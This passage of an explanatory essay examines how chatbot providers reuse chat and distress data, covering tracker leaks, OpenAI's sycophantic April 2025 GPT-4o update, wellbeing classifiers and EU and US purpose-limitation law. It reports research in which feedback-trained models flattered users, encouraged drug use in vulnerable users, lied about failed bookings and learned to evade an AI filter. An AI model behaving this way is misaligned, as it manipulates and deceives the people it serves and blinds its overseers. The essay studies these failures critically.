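Christakis left Meta AI out of his comparison because it is built into WhatsApp, Instagram, Messenger and Facebook, so its privacy also depends on those platforms. That integration also makes chats more useful for advertising. In October 2025, Meta announced that from December 16 it would use people's interactions with Meta AI to personalize the posts and ads they see on its platforms, so someone who chats about hiking might see ads for boots.

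Meta said it would not use conversations about topics such as health, religion, politics or sexual orientation to show people ads. This exclusion resembles OpenAI's and has the same side effect. The main difference is where the ads appear. OpenAI uses chats to choose ads in ChatGPT, while Meta's announcement covered ads on platforms where people may not be thinking about their chats.

Meta's policy documents that the company uses ordinary chat data for advertising, but it does not show that Meta uses distress scores or other safety labels in the same way.

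### What reached outside trackers

Chats can also reach advertising companies without anyone deciding to share them. Many websites run trackers, which are small programs from other companies that report what visitors do. The same tracker that might report that someone looked at running shoes on a shop's website can report what someone confided on a chatbot's website.

In *Prompt like a Butterfly, Sting like a Tracker*, Oliveira, Sanchez and colleagues tested the websites of nine chatbot services and the Android apps of the eight that had one. IMDEA Networks, a research institute in Madrid, led the study. The researchers examined the software's code and recorded the data it sent while running. They compared results for different cookie choices, subscription plans and access settings.

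Researchers identified 44 outside organizations across these services, with at least one advertising or tracking company on every service. Six of the nine websites and three of the eight apps disclosed conversation material to outsiders, including chat links, chat titles, users' prompts and screenshots. They often sent this material with a lasting identifier that could connect it to a person.

The study concerns chat data in general and doesn't show that safety labels reached trackers. But a chat title can reveal as much as a label. Suppose a chatbot names Maya's conversation "Coping after a failed exam" and uses that name as the web page's title. A tracker that routinely collects page titles then sends those words to its owner. If it also sends Maya's email address, even hashed, the owner may be able to identify her.

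*Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), another study of chatbot websites, found that many leaks happen this way. The study recorded network traffic and traced each leak to the code responsible. Trackers received chat titles, users' exact prompts and their registered email addresses. Many of the leaks seemed unintentional, because the code collected general information about each page and the page title happened to summarize a private conversation.

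This resembles the innocent explanation for Twitter's use of security phone numbers. It is quite plausible for a title but harder to accept for a user's exact words, because a provider should notice those when it tests what its website sends out.

Links to chats can expose even more, because some services let anyone with a chat's link open it. A tracker that receives the link could in principle read the whole conversation. IMDEA Networks' *Your conversations with AI may not be as private as you think*, which describes an earlier stage of the research, reported that Grok and Perplexity sent such links to Meta's tracker. Grok also exposed users' exact words to TikTok through Open Graph metadata, the hidden text that websites provide for link previews.

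These experiments are strong evidence that the material left the chatbot services, but not of what happened to it afterwards. A researcher can watch data travel to Meta or TikTok but can't see whether anyone there opened a link or used a title to choose an ad. The earlier stage also left out Gemini, Copilot and Meta AI, whose owners run their own tracking networks and would not need an outside tracker to connect chats with other data.

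Trackers could also undermine a careful rule about sensitive chats. For example, a provider might refuse to show ads beside a conversation about grief while a tracker on the same page sends the conversation's title to an advertising company.

Oliveira and colleagues found that some trackers became active only after people accepted optional cookies, so users can lower the risk a little by refusing those cookies. Providers could reduce the risk much more by giving every chat page the same neutral title and requiring a login to open any chat that the user has not chosen to share. The researchers reported the problems to the affected companies and data protection authorities.

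## How feedback and wellbeing measures can steer a model toward retention

When OpenAI trains on Maya's thumbs-down, her complaint about one cold answer can affect how ChatGPT talks to everyone else. This reuse is harder to spot than a matched phone number or a sold browsing history because no data leaves the company and no advertiser learns anything. Outsiders can see only that the chatbot's manner has changed.

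### From a click to a new chatbot

Suppose Maya fails a chemistry exam and asks ChatGPT whether she should drop the course, and it offers her two answers to choose from. The first is that a single failed exam is a poor reason to quit and that she could talk to her tutor. The second is that the course never deserved her. Many people would pick the flattering answer late on a bad night.

A developer can collect millions of such choices, or thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and use them to train a reward model, a program that predicts how much users will like an answer. In a common version, the probability that users prefer answer B to answer A is 1 / (1 + e^(−(b − a))), where a and b are the answers' scores. If 60% of people choose the flattering answer over the honest one, its score will be higher by ln(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41. The developer then scores many of the chatbot's answers and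 adjusts it so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Because the flattering answer always scores higher, training can push the chatbot toward it for everyone, including the 40% who preferred honesty.

Developers use other rewards to hold this in check. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and in line with the company's published rules for model behavior, as well as whether users like them. A lot depends on the weights. Suppose the honest answer scores 0.8 for quality and 0.5 for how much users like it, while the flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9:

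| Weight on users' liking | Honest answer's total | Flattering answer's total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| 33% | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 50% | 0.65 | 0.75 |

A developer who raised the weight from 20% to 50%, perhaps because thumbs-down ratings are useful for finding mistakes, would unintentionally make the model flatter users more.

Once a new version passes its other checks, OpenAI runs an A/B test with a small number of users and compares ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. Staff then decide whether to release it. But the test relies on much the same reactions as the training did. If people like flattery, a flattering model will do well in both, so the A/B test is a poor way to catch this mistake.

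### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

This happened to OpenAI with GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The best evidence comes from the company's account and from Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees.

By April 2025, the share of people who came back daily or weekly had become an important measure at OpenAI. Engineers made many versions of an update, picked the handful with the best intelligence and safety scores, and tested those on users. A version called HH won. Four employees told the Times that users preferred its answers and were more likely to return to it daily.

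According to OpenAI, the update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy (the tendency to tell people what they want to hear).

Before a release, the Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, tests the new version by talking to it. A member of the team told the Times that the team had said HH felt off. The model was too eager to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly, and three employees said the team opened a Slack channel to discuss its sycophancy. OpenAI gives a milder account, acknowledging that some testers found the model "slightly off" but saying that hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that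 some testers were more worried about tone and style.

The accounts differ on how clearly staff named the problem but agree on how OpenAI made the decision. It released HH because the people who had tried it liked it, and later said this was the wrong call. It had no pre-release test that measured sycophancy, which might have supported the testers' impression of a problem. Its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

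OpenAI completed the release on Friday, April 25. Users soon complained that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses, and one got it to say that a "soggy cereal cafe" had potential. On Sunday night the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. But that version, known as GG, was one of the updates that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called too sycophantic. The company kept GG for its improvements in math, science and coding.

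The episode shows engagement evidence overriding a safety judgment, but it does not show that OpenAI mined its safety logs to make ChatGPT more appealing. The evidence for HH was users' ratings and visits, and the company's investigators were not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or distress. The Raine complaint describes automated self-harm scores, but neither account of the update connects such scores with HH. Neither account says that OpenAI trained HH to bring people back, either. The return rate influenced the company's later choice of which version to release.

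The ratings themselves are a borderline case. As OpenAI points out, users often click thumbs-down to report a fault, which makes the click a kind of oversight data. These users probably expect the company to improve the chatbot, but not to train it to win more thumbs-ups.

### How much the feedback changed

The Wall Street Journal later gave more detail about this training in an article reposted by Low (2025), *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*. OpenAI showed users pairs of answers millions of times a day and trained GPT-4o on a summary of their preferences. Staff called this "local user preference optimization", or LUPO. One person who worked on the model described the resulting rise in daily users as a "wow" bump. Some staff had warned that relying too heavily on these signals could make the model unsafe.

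Early versions of GPT-4o that OpenAI had trained heavily on user preferences improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning, but they did far better than expected on LM Arena, a public site where people compare two models' answers and vote for one. This suggests that the training made GPT-4o more likable without making it much more capable. The evidence is only suggestive, because it comes from unnamed insiders and OpenAI changed other things too. People may also prefer an answer for good reasons that a science test does not measure, such as clearer writing.

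### How OpenAI labeled emotional conversations

To find out whether a friendlier chatbot is bad for some people, a company has to measure more than whether users approve of it. OpenAI started doing so with the MIT Media Lab in late 2024. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe et al., 2025) describes 25 classifiers for detecting emotional signs in conversations.

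Each classifier is a question put to a language model. For example, the language model answers yes, no or unsure when asked whether the chatbot's message contains a pet name such as "sweetie". Five broad classifiers first check a whole conversation for loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, self-esteem issues and possible dependence on the chatbot. If a broad classifier flags the conversation, the software runs the narrower ones linked to it. Of the 20 narrower classifiers, 12 apply to the user's messages, six to the chatbot's, and two to exchanges between them.

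The researchers ran the classifiers on more than 3 million conversations without anyone reading the text. They focused on people who talked to ChatGPT aloud in its Advanced Voice Mode. The researchers compared "power users", who had ranked among the 1,000 heaviest users on a given day, with a random sample. They also collected 4,076 survey responses.

Most power users rarely or never triggered most of the classifiers. The top tenth triggered them regularly, and a few people did so in more than half of their conversations. People who considered ChatGPT a friend also had more conversations that the classifiers flagged for loneliness, vulnerability or dependence. That comparison covered only about 400 users, but it is some evidence that the classifiers measure something real.

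The researchers didn't store the text of the conversations, which protected users from staff who might want to read them. But they linked the classifiers' results to internal user identifiers to see whether each person's emotional use was rising or falling. For each user, they calculated the daily share of conversations that set off a classifier and fitted a straight line to the results. A growth team could also use this record to see which users were becoming more attached. Nothing in the study suggests that OpenAI used it that way.

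### What the four-week trial found

The partners also ran a randomized trial, described in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). Of the 2,539 people they recruited, 981 completed it. They asked participants to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text chat, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice, and to personal conversations, impersonal ones or ones of the person's choice. This made nine groups of about 109 people each.

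Participants were slightly less lonely at the end of the four weeks, but they also socialized slightly less with other people. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so the holidays or the time of year could explain both changes. People who spent more time with ChatGPT ended up lonelier, socialized less and were more emotionally dependent on it.

People with the engaging voice used the chatbot for an average of 6.16 minutes a day, 42% longer than the 4.35 minutes averaged by those with text chat. Yet for a given amount of use, they reported less loneliness and less dependence than the text group, although the advantage shrank among people who used it longest. A more appealing chatbot can therefore raise use without necessarily making its users worse off, so a rise in retention is not always a sign of harm.

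In *Balancing promise and concern in AI therapy*, Ophir and colleagues (2025) argue that the trial does not show that heavy use causes harm. Its researchers randomly assigned voices and topics, but participants chose how long to talk, so lonely people may have talked more. The effects were small, and even the heaviest user averaged less than 28 minutes a day. Ophir and colleagues add that the lack of clear evidence of harm does not establish safety.

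Fang and colleagues adjusted for how lonely each person was at the start of the trial, which weakens one of their critics' arguments. The critics imagine a man called Jonny who starts out extremely lonely, uses the chatbot a lot and improves, but is still lonelier than most people at the end. They think the analysis would wrongly count his final loneliness against the chatbot. But Jonny would have ended up less lonely than the model predicted given his starting loneliness, which would count in the chatbot's favor. The critics' broader objection still holds, because someone whose life got worse during the month might have become lonelier and turned to ChatGPT more as a result. The dependence results have a further problem because the trial's "starting" scores came from the end of the first week, when people had already been using the chatbot for several days.

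### How far to trust the classifiers

Phang and colleagues checked each classifier against only a small set of internal examples. They warn that the results describe general patterns and are not precise judgments about individual conversations. In the trial, they flagged a conversation if any single message set off a classifier, which makes errors more likely in long conversations. A classifier that wrongly flags 1% of messages would wrongly flag about 10% of ten-message conversations and 63% of 100-message conversations. The researchers acknowledged this bias and ran an analysis that adjusted for it.

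An anonymous campaign page, *Americans against behavioral surveillance at scale without psychosocial validation* (2026), objects that the classifiers have no disclosed error rates, that nobody has shown their categories match real psychological states, and that people they mislabel cannot appeal. These complaints are reasonable if a company uses the labels to treat individuals differently.

The campaign overreaches elsewhere, though. It claims the study ignored the platform's design, but six of the classifiers are applied to the chatbot's messages, and the trial varied the chatbot's personality. It also cites Ophir and colleagues as critics of the classifiers, but their article is about the trial.

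*Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations* describes a better check, which compares a classifier with human judgment. Two people independently coded 370 randomly chosen conversations, and a third person settled the 22 on which they disagreed.

*How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a study of users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, tested a classifier meant to find conversations in which people mainly express themselves rather than ask for something. Only 35% of the conversations it flagged belonged in that category, because people often mix a personal disclosure with a practical request. OpenAI's classifier was different but had to make a similar distinction.

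### What access to a vulnerability label changes

Suppose a chatbot provider with a million users tests a warmer style. Its classifiers have flagged 50,000 of those users as vulnerable. The warmer style raises the return rate by 10 percentage points among them and lowers it by 1 point among everyone else, who find it cloying.

| Who gets the warmer style | Flagged users who return | Other users who return | Change in overall return rate |
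| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone | 5,000 more | 9,500 fewer | −0.45 points |
| Only flagged users | 5,000 more | No change | +0.50 points |

If the growth team can't see the label, it learns only that the new style loses 0.45 points, and rejects it. With access to the label, the team can adopt the same style for the flagged users alone and gain half a point. Nobody on the team has to want to exploit vulnerable people, since the change would look like ordinary personalization.

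The label would be just as useful to a safety team. Without it, the team might see only the overall fall of 0.45 points and miss that vulnerable users had become much more likely to return. Phang and colleagues warn that effects on a small group may disappear in platform-wide averages. A team that noticed the rise could investigate whether those 5,000 people were getting better help or becoming dependent. The return rate can't distinguish between the two, but a later questionnaire about dependence and contact with friends might.

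If dependence had risen, the provider could withhold the warmer style from flagged users or subtract a dependence score from the chatbot's reward during training. But if it allowed such changes only when they did not reduce visits, this rule would protect visits the way Meta's guardrail protected revenue.

A classifier can be far too inaccurate for the safety team to treat a flagged user as a person in crisis, yet accurate enough for the growth team to increase retention. Suppose only 35% of flagged users are really vulnerable, and the other 65% dislike the warmer style as much as everyone else does. The flagged group's return rate would still rise by 0.35 × 10 − 0.65 × 1 = 2.85 points. Targeting would raise the return rate as long as more than one in 11 flagged users were vulnerable.

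### Detecting unhealthy attachment

Some evidence already suggests that similar classifiers could help protect people. ChatGPT had assured a user named Allan Brooks that he was a genius who could save the world. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, applied some of OpenAI's classifiers to Brooks's chats. In a sample of 200 messages, more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages showed "unwavering agreement" with Brooks, according to *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT’s delusional spirals*. An automatic alert could have prompted a review or a change of model much earlier in the conversation. At the time of that report, OpenAI had not committed to using the classifiers in its product.

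*Response and Prompt Evaluation to Prevent Parasocial Relationships with Chatbots* (2025) tests a simpler approach, in which a general-purpose language model checks the whole dialogue for signs of one-sided emotional attachment. The model evaluates each dialogue five times, and the developer decides how many positive results should trigger a warning. The test used only 30 dialogues, all written by an AI model, so it shows that the approach is feasible but not how well it would work with real people.

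### When the model finds vulnerable users by itself

A chatbot can often detect from the conversation alone that someone is vulnerable, and training on feedback can teach it to act on this. Hiding the label from the growth team, or keeping it out of the training data, may therefore not be enough to prevent this.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model its developer had already trained to be safe. Other language models played the users and rated its answers. The researchers then trained the model to produce more answers like those with good ratings, and repeated the process several times.

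Some simulated users talked about a problem such as drug use and gave good ratings if the chatbot encouraged them. Others asked it to book a trip and reacted badly when they learned that the booking tool had failed. Within a few rounds of training, the model learned to encourage drug use and to claim that failed bookings had succeeded.

The researchers then made the therapy conversations more realistic by having only 2% of users reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognize these users from descriptions of their character and gave them harmful encouragement, while it gave the other 98% appropriate advice. The descriptions hinted that the 2% were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot, but Williams and colleagues report that the result held without such hints.

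This resembles the example of the warmer style, but no growth team is involved. Nobody gave the model a vulnerability label or told it to treat anyone differently. It learned to make the distinction because treating users differently earned better ratings.

Standard tests missed much of the damage. The harmful models often scored no worse than the original on benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity, and any difference disappeared when only 2% of users were vulnerable. Mixing safety examples into the training improved the benchmark scores but did little to stop the harmful behavior. Similarly, HH did well in most of OpenAI's automated evaluations.

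Williams and colleagues also used another AI model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data. This often helped, but in the booking conversations the chatbot stopped lying about its failures and instead tried to talk users out of their trips, which was harder for the filter to detect. More generally, using an AI monitor's scores as a training reward can make the monitor less informative, because a model may learn to avoid being flagged while continuing the behavior.

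These experiments show what training on feedback can do, but not how often it has these effects in real products. The users were simulated, and the researchers chose situations in which they expected trouble. A large company would also use many other reward signals. The 2% result is still worrying because a model can learn harmful behavior even when only a few users approve of responses that harm them.

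### Why developers need safety data

The people who train chatbots need access to some safety data. They can't fix harmful answers they never see, and they can't test whether a new model treats distressed users better without examples of distress. OpenAI's changes after the GPT-4o update are good evidence for this.

OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its release process and promised to let concerns about a model's behavior block a release even when A/B tests look good. In August 2025 it released GPT-5, which was less validating and pushed back against delusions. It also estimated from a sample of conversations that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. That would be about 560,000 of its 800 million weekly users at the time, although OpenAI has cautioned that the estimate "may significantly change as we learn more", according to the Pulitzer Center.

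In October 2025, OpenAI said an update had led to 65% fewer responses that fell short of its mental health guidelines. OpenAI measured this itself, but outside tests also found progress. Psychiatrists at Stanford, working with the child-safety group Common Sense Media, found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns in long conversations. The MIT lab that had worked with OpenAI found a clear improvement in simulated crises, but the model still struggled when people described feeling addicted to chatbots, the problem most closely tied to retention.

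Developers may not act on evidence even when they have it. After the 2025 studies, safety researchers suggested reminding people in very long sessions to take a break. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that the researchers weren't sure how hard to push the product team, and that some colleagues thought the trial was too small and not rigorous enough. OpenAI introduced the reminders only months later, after reports that some users had been badly affected. The trial did have weaknesses, but OpenAI apparently required stronger evidence for a reminder that might shorten sessions than for HH, which had needed only a favorable A/B test to reach all users.

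Many users also disliked the safer model, GPT-5. They found it cold, and some felt they had lost a friend, so OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers. *AI Craziness Mitigation Efforts* reports that people also hated it when OpenAI then began sending sensitive GPT-4o conversations to GPT-5. Their objections deserve some weight, since adults can reasonably want a warm chatbot and most will come to no harm. But users who had become dependent on GPT-4o would also be attached to it, so complaints alone can't show whether OpenAI had been too cautious.

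In October 2025, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily users by 5% by year's end. In December, Altman called for "better use of user signals". OpenAI told the Journal that it had adjusted its training to keep such feedback from becoming too powerful, and that it balanced it with expert review and safety testing.

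In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement about the failed update, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to "long-term user satisfaction". That would be an improvement if OpenAI measured satisfaction by asking people months later whether ChatGPT had been good for them. Measuring it by how many people came back would count users who had become dependent as very satisfied.

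## What the law says about a second use

In Europe, a chatbot provider that wanted to use distress scores to raise user retention would have to show that this use was compatible with its original purpose for collecting the data. In the United States, it would mostly have to avoid contradicting what it had told its users.

### Europe's compatibility test

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), sets out purpose limitation in Article 5(1)(b). A company must collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and must not process it further in ways incompatible with those purposes. A use the company didn't plan at the start can therefore be lawful if it is compatible with them.

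The Article 29 Data Protection Working Party, a group of Europe's data protection regulators, explained the principle in *Opinion 03/2013 on purpose limitation* (2013). The regulators wrote it under an earlier law and it doesn't bind courts, but it is still useful because the GDPR's test closely follows the one they recommended.

A purpose has to be specific enough for people to tell which uses it covers. The regulators gave "improving users' experience" and "IT-security purposes" as examples of purposes that are usually too vague. OpenAI's reasons for estimating users' location include security and a better product experience, which are close to both examples, though a company can add detail elsewhere. Funta and Kohlenz (2026) similarly doubt that model training and algorithmic optimization are specific enough.

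If a company wants to use data for a new purpose and has neither the person's consent nor a specific law to rely on, Article 6(4) requires it to consider the link between the two purposes, the context in which it collected the data, the nature of the data, the possible consequences for people, and the safeguards. The article doesn't assign weights to these factors, and good safeguards can partly make up for a weak link between the purposes.

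A company has to consider whether a reasonable person in the user's position would expect the new use. The regulators rejected a simpler test that would only compare the new use with the wording of the privacy policy, because they thought it would encourage companies to write legalistic policies that left room for later uses.

### One distress score, four uses

Suppose Maya spends a term in Paris and uses the hypothetical provider whose log appeared earlier. Its classifier gives her message about the failed exam a distress score of 0.87. The provider has told users that it scores messages to find people in crisis and offer them help, but it would also like to use the scores in three other ways:

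| Factor | Fixing the model | Suppressing ads | Timing notifications |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Link with crisis help | Close, since a bad answer can make a crisis worse | Fairly close, if the aim is to protect her | Weak |
| Context | She would probably expect it | She may not expect the ad system to know | She would be surprised |
| Nature of the data | Sensitive, and may include the whole chat | Sensitive, but a yes or no is enough | Sensitive, with a record of when she returns |
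| Consequences | Better answers, but the model may retain traces of her chat | Fewer ads at a bad moment | More use, perhaps dependence |
| Possible safeguards | Remove names, delete copies | Discard the signal immediately | Hard to add without defeating the aim |

The table leaves out crisis help because that is the original purpose, and the compatibility test applies only to different ones. The harder problem is Article 9, which prohibits processing health data unless an exception applies. In a 2022 Lithuanian case about officials' declarations of interests, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that data can count as sensitive even if it reveals a sensitive fact only indirectly. A distress score could therefore count as health data even though it is not a diagnosis.

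If Maya's score is health data, the provider could ask for her explicit consent when she signs up. The exception for protecting someone's vital interests applies only if that person is physically or legally unable to consent, and a student typing messages can usually consent. Lawyers would probably agree that crisis help is a proper purpose but disagree about which exception covers it.

A useful precedent for reusing oversight data to fix the model is the Court of Justice of the EU's *Digi Távközlési és Szolgáltató Kft. v Nemzeti Adatvédelmi és Információszabadság Hatóság* (2022). Digi, a Hungarian internet and television company, copied the data of about a third of its private customers into a test database after a server failure in April 2018, and then didn't delete the copy. Nearly 18 months later, an "ethical hacker" told Digi that he had accessed data on about 322,000 people. Hungary's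 data protection authority fined the company about €248,000.

The court left the final decision to Hungarian judges, but it found a specific link between correcting errors and providing the service that customers had signed up for. It also thought customers could expect this use. But Digi had to delete the copy once it had fixed the errors. Digi said it had kept the data by oversight, but the court considered that irrelevant. Under this reasoning, Twitter's explanation that it had used security numbers by mistake would presumably not have helped it much either.

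By the same reasoning, the provider could use Maya's chat to find out why its model answered badly. But the court had seen no sign that Digi's data was sensitive, and Digi could empty its test database when it finished. If the provider trains a model on Maya's chat, it can delete the chat but can't easily remove the chat's influence on the model. Lawyers who accept tests on flagged chats could therefore still disagree about training on them.

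Ad suppression is also open to argument. In one of the regulators' examples, a vehicle registry gives a carmaker the owners' details so that it can recall dangerous cars. The regulators thought this was probably compatible because it protected the owners and the contract prohibited marketing. In another example, a supermarket searches its loyalty-card data for customers who buy a lot of alcohol or fatty food and sends them health advice. The regulators saw serious problems with this despite the good intentions, because customers wouldn't expect it, some would feel singled out, and the supermarket could have put leaflets in its shops instead.

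Ad suppression resembles the recall if the ad system receives only a yes or no for the current page and then discards it, but it looks more like the supermarket if the provider keeps a lasting list of distressed users. The provider's case is also weaker if it removes ads mainly to protect advertisers, which is a commercial purpose and one OpenAI says some of its exclusions serve.

Suppose the provider finds that distressed users are most likely to return if they get a notification at 11 the next evening, and schedules Maya's for then. This use is probably incompatible with the original purpose. The regulators describe a bus company that makes its drivers take a breathalyzer test before each shift and secretly uses the recorded times to catch latecomers. They find a strong indication of incompatibility because the company uses a safety check for an unrelated purpose that could harm the drivers.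 They are also concerned about a doctor who gives his wife, a travel agent, details of patients who have just left hospital so that she can offer them holidays.

The provider's best reply would be that the notification is a check-in. A message that asks how Maya is feeling and gives a helpline number could be part of crisis help, and some lawyers would accept that. How the provider chose the sending time would be good evidence of its purpose. If it tried several times of day and kept the one that brought the most people back, its purpose was retention, whatever the message said. The provider's claim would be much stronger if clinicians had chosen the time and the provider would keep it even if fewer people returned.

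The provider could also ask Maya for consent to the notifications. Article 7 requires the request to be clear and separate from other matters, so a sentence in the terms of service would not be enough. She must also be able to withdraw her consent as easily as she gave it.

The GDPR treats statistical use of data as compatible with the original purpose if suitable safeguards are in place, so a growth team might be allowed to compare return rates for people scoring above and below 0.80. But recital 162, part of the GDPR's explanatory text, excludes using such results for decisions about a particular person. The provider might therefore be allowed to learn when distressed users tend to come back, but not to use that to decide when to notify Maya.

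Lawyers also discuss whether a compatible use needs its own legal basis. Under Recital 50 of the GDPR, it doesn't, but Thomas Helbing's *Change of Purpose (Article 6(4) GDPR)* stresses that the compatibility test is not a ground for processing. A careful provider would identify a legal basis anyway.

### Changes to the test

EU lawmakers may soon make it easier to use personal data to develop AI. On October 21, 2026, the member states agreed on their position on the data part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. According to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), their text would expressly allow companies to process personal data on the basis of legitimate interests when they develop or operate AI. This legal basis requires no consent, but users' interests and rights can override the company's. The change is not yet law, and the European Parliament expects to settle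 its own position in February 2027.

Even if the change passes, it may not settle whether a second use is compatible. The Working Party wrote that a company can't make an incompatible use lawful just by finding a new legal basis. But the change also covers operating AI, which could cause disputes because software that times notifications may itself be an AI system.

The UK's version of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* now has its own compatibility test, in Article 8A. UK law treats some protective uses, such as safeguarding vulnerable people, as compatible. This makes it easier to reuse commercial data for safety, but not to reuse safety data commercially. In 2025, the UK's data protection regulator consulted on draft guidance for companies that profile users for online safety. Purpose limitation applies to those profiles too.

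### Broken promises in the United States

The United States has no general federal privacy law with a compatibility test. The FTC instead relies mainly on the ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. Twitter's use of security phone numbers for ads fits this definition because the company had told people it was collecting the numbers for a different reason.

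Suppose two providers use distress scores to time notifications. Provider A has told its users that it uses the scores only to offer help. Provider B says on its sign-up screen that it analyzes conversations, including signs of mood, to personalize its service and encourage people to return. Provider A has deceived its users and Provider B probably hasn't, even though Maya gets the same notification from both. The company that makes the more protective promise therefore runs the greater legal risk, so a cautious lawyer may well advise a client to promise less.

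Broad disclosure doesn't always protect a company, and it didn't protect Twitter, whose privacy policy mentioned ads. A company also takes a risk if it collects data under one policy and then rewrites the policy to allow more uses of it. In 2004, the FTC treated a retroactive change of this kind by the reading-course seller Gateway Learning as unfair.

The FTC can also challenge a practice as unfair without showing that the company misled anyone, as it did in part of its case against Avast. It must then show that the practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, that consumers can't reasonably avoid the injury, and that the benefits don't outweigh it. Unfairness would be much harder to prove for a well-timed notification than for a sign-up screen that gives the wrong reason.

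Some states have stricter rules. Washington's My Health My Data Act of 2023 covers health information that a company infers with an algorithm, which probably includes distress scores. The company generally needs consent unless the data is necessary to provide what the person asked for. Provider B would therefore need more than a broad disclosure for users in Washington, but the law would not protect Maya at home in Ohio.

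### Deleting the model

Model deletion is intended to take away what a company built with misused data, which a fine would let it keep. In 2021, for example, the FTC required Everalbum, the maker of a photo storage app, to delete face recognition models it had developed with users' photos, after alleging that the company had misled users about face recognition. The order against Avast similarly requires the company to delete products and algorithms derived from its browsing data.

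Having to delete a model can be a stronger threat than a fine, because the model may be worth far more than the penalty. But investigators first have to establish which models used the data. If a provider trains a model on Maya's chat and millions of others, then uses that model's answers to train another, it is unclear how far the deletion should go. It would also be hard to justify destroying a model that millions of people rely on when only a tiny share of its training data came from misused distress flags.

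Deletion may also remove a useful safety tool. If the provider had used the same chats to train both a notification system and its distress classifier, an order to delete everything built from those chats would include the classifier and leave people in crisis with less protection.

In other cases there would be hardly anything to delete. The provider could use a simple rule that sends a notification at 11 p.m. to everyone who scored above 0.80 the day before. An engineer could easily delete that rule, but the growth team would still know that sending at 11 p.m. worked.

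### Stricter rules for age checks and bias tests

Lawmakers and regulators have been much more specific about data collected for a single protective purpose. The best American example concerns the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), which requires many online services to get a parent's consent before collecting personal information from a child under 13. This creates a problem for age checks, because a service may have to collect a child's data to find out that the user is a child.

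The FTC's *COPPA* enforcement statement of February 25, 2026, addresses this problem. The FTC will not take action under the COPPA rule against a general-audience or mixed-audience service for collecting data to determine a user's age without parental consent, if the service meets these conditions:

- It uses and discloses the data for no other purpose.
- It shares the data only with companies that it has reason to believe can protect it, and that promise in writing to do so, not to reuse it, and to delete it promptly after the check.
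- It keeps the data no longer than the check requires.
- It explains in its privacy policy what it collects for age checks.
- It uses reasonable security.
- It takes reasonable steps to choose a method that is likely to be fairly accurate.

The service must also follow the rest of the COPPA rule. If an age check shows that a user is 11, the service then knows the user is a child and must treat the user as the rule requires.

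In the statement, the FTC uses its enforcement discretion to announce which cases it won't bring. Cooley's *FTC Issues COPPA Enforcement Discretion Policy to Incentivize Use of Age Verification* (2026) points out that the statement changes neither the act nor the rule. A company that reuses age-check data loses the promised protection, but the reuse is not automatically illegal. The FTC can also withdraw the statement, and it plans to review the rule.

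The conditions work better for selfies than for age prediction, although the statement expressly covers tools that infer age from signals, as OpenAI's does. A provider can delete a selfie after the check, but it needs chat histories and activity times for other reasons. The ban on other uses applies to information collected to determine age, so it may do little to restrict ordinary usage data that a company later uses for age prediction.

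It is also unclear whether a provider could use the resulting age estimate to select people for ads. Age checks are meant to support protections such as withholding ads from children, but using the same estimate to target adults with ads looks more like a second use.

Australia restricts the reuse of personal information collected for age checks. Since December 10, 2025, major social media platforms there have had to take reasonable steps to keep under-16s from holding accounts. Under the Online Safety Amendment (Social Media Minimum Age) Act 2024, a company that collects personal information for these checks can't use it for anything else, including engagement optimization and advertising, unless the person consents or an exception applies, such as a use required by law. Consent must be voluntary, informed, current, specific and unambiguous. The company must also destroy the information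 after using it for the purposes for which it was collected.

The EU takes a similar approach to sensitive data in bias tests. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) added Article 4a to the AI Act, the EU's main AI law. To check whether its distress classifier misses more people from one ethnic group than another, a provider may need data on ethnicity, which companies normally have little freedom to use.

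According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the new article allows such tests on high-risk AI systems only when they are strictly necessary and synthetic or anonymized data would not work. The provider must put technical limits on reuse and delete the data after correcting the bias. The article also allows the tests on other AI systems and models. It entered into force on July 27, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*, although Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that many obligations for high-risk systems now begin only on December 2, 2027.

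### Why engagement is harder to restrict

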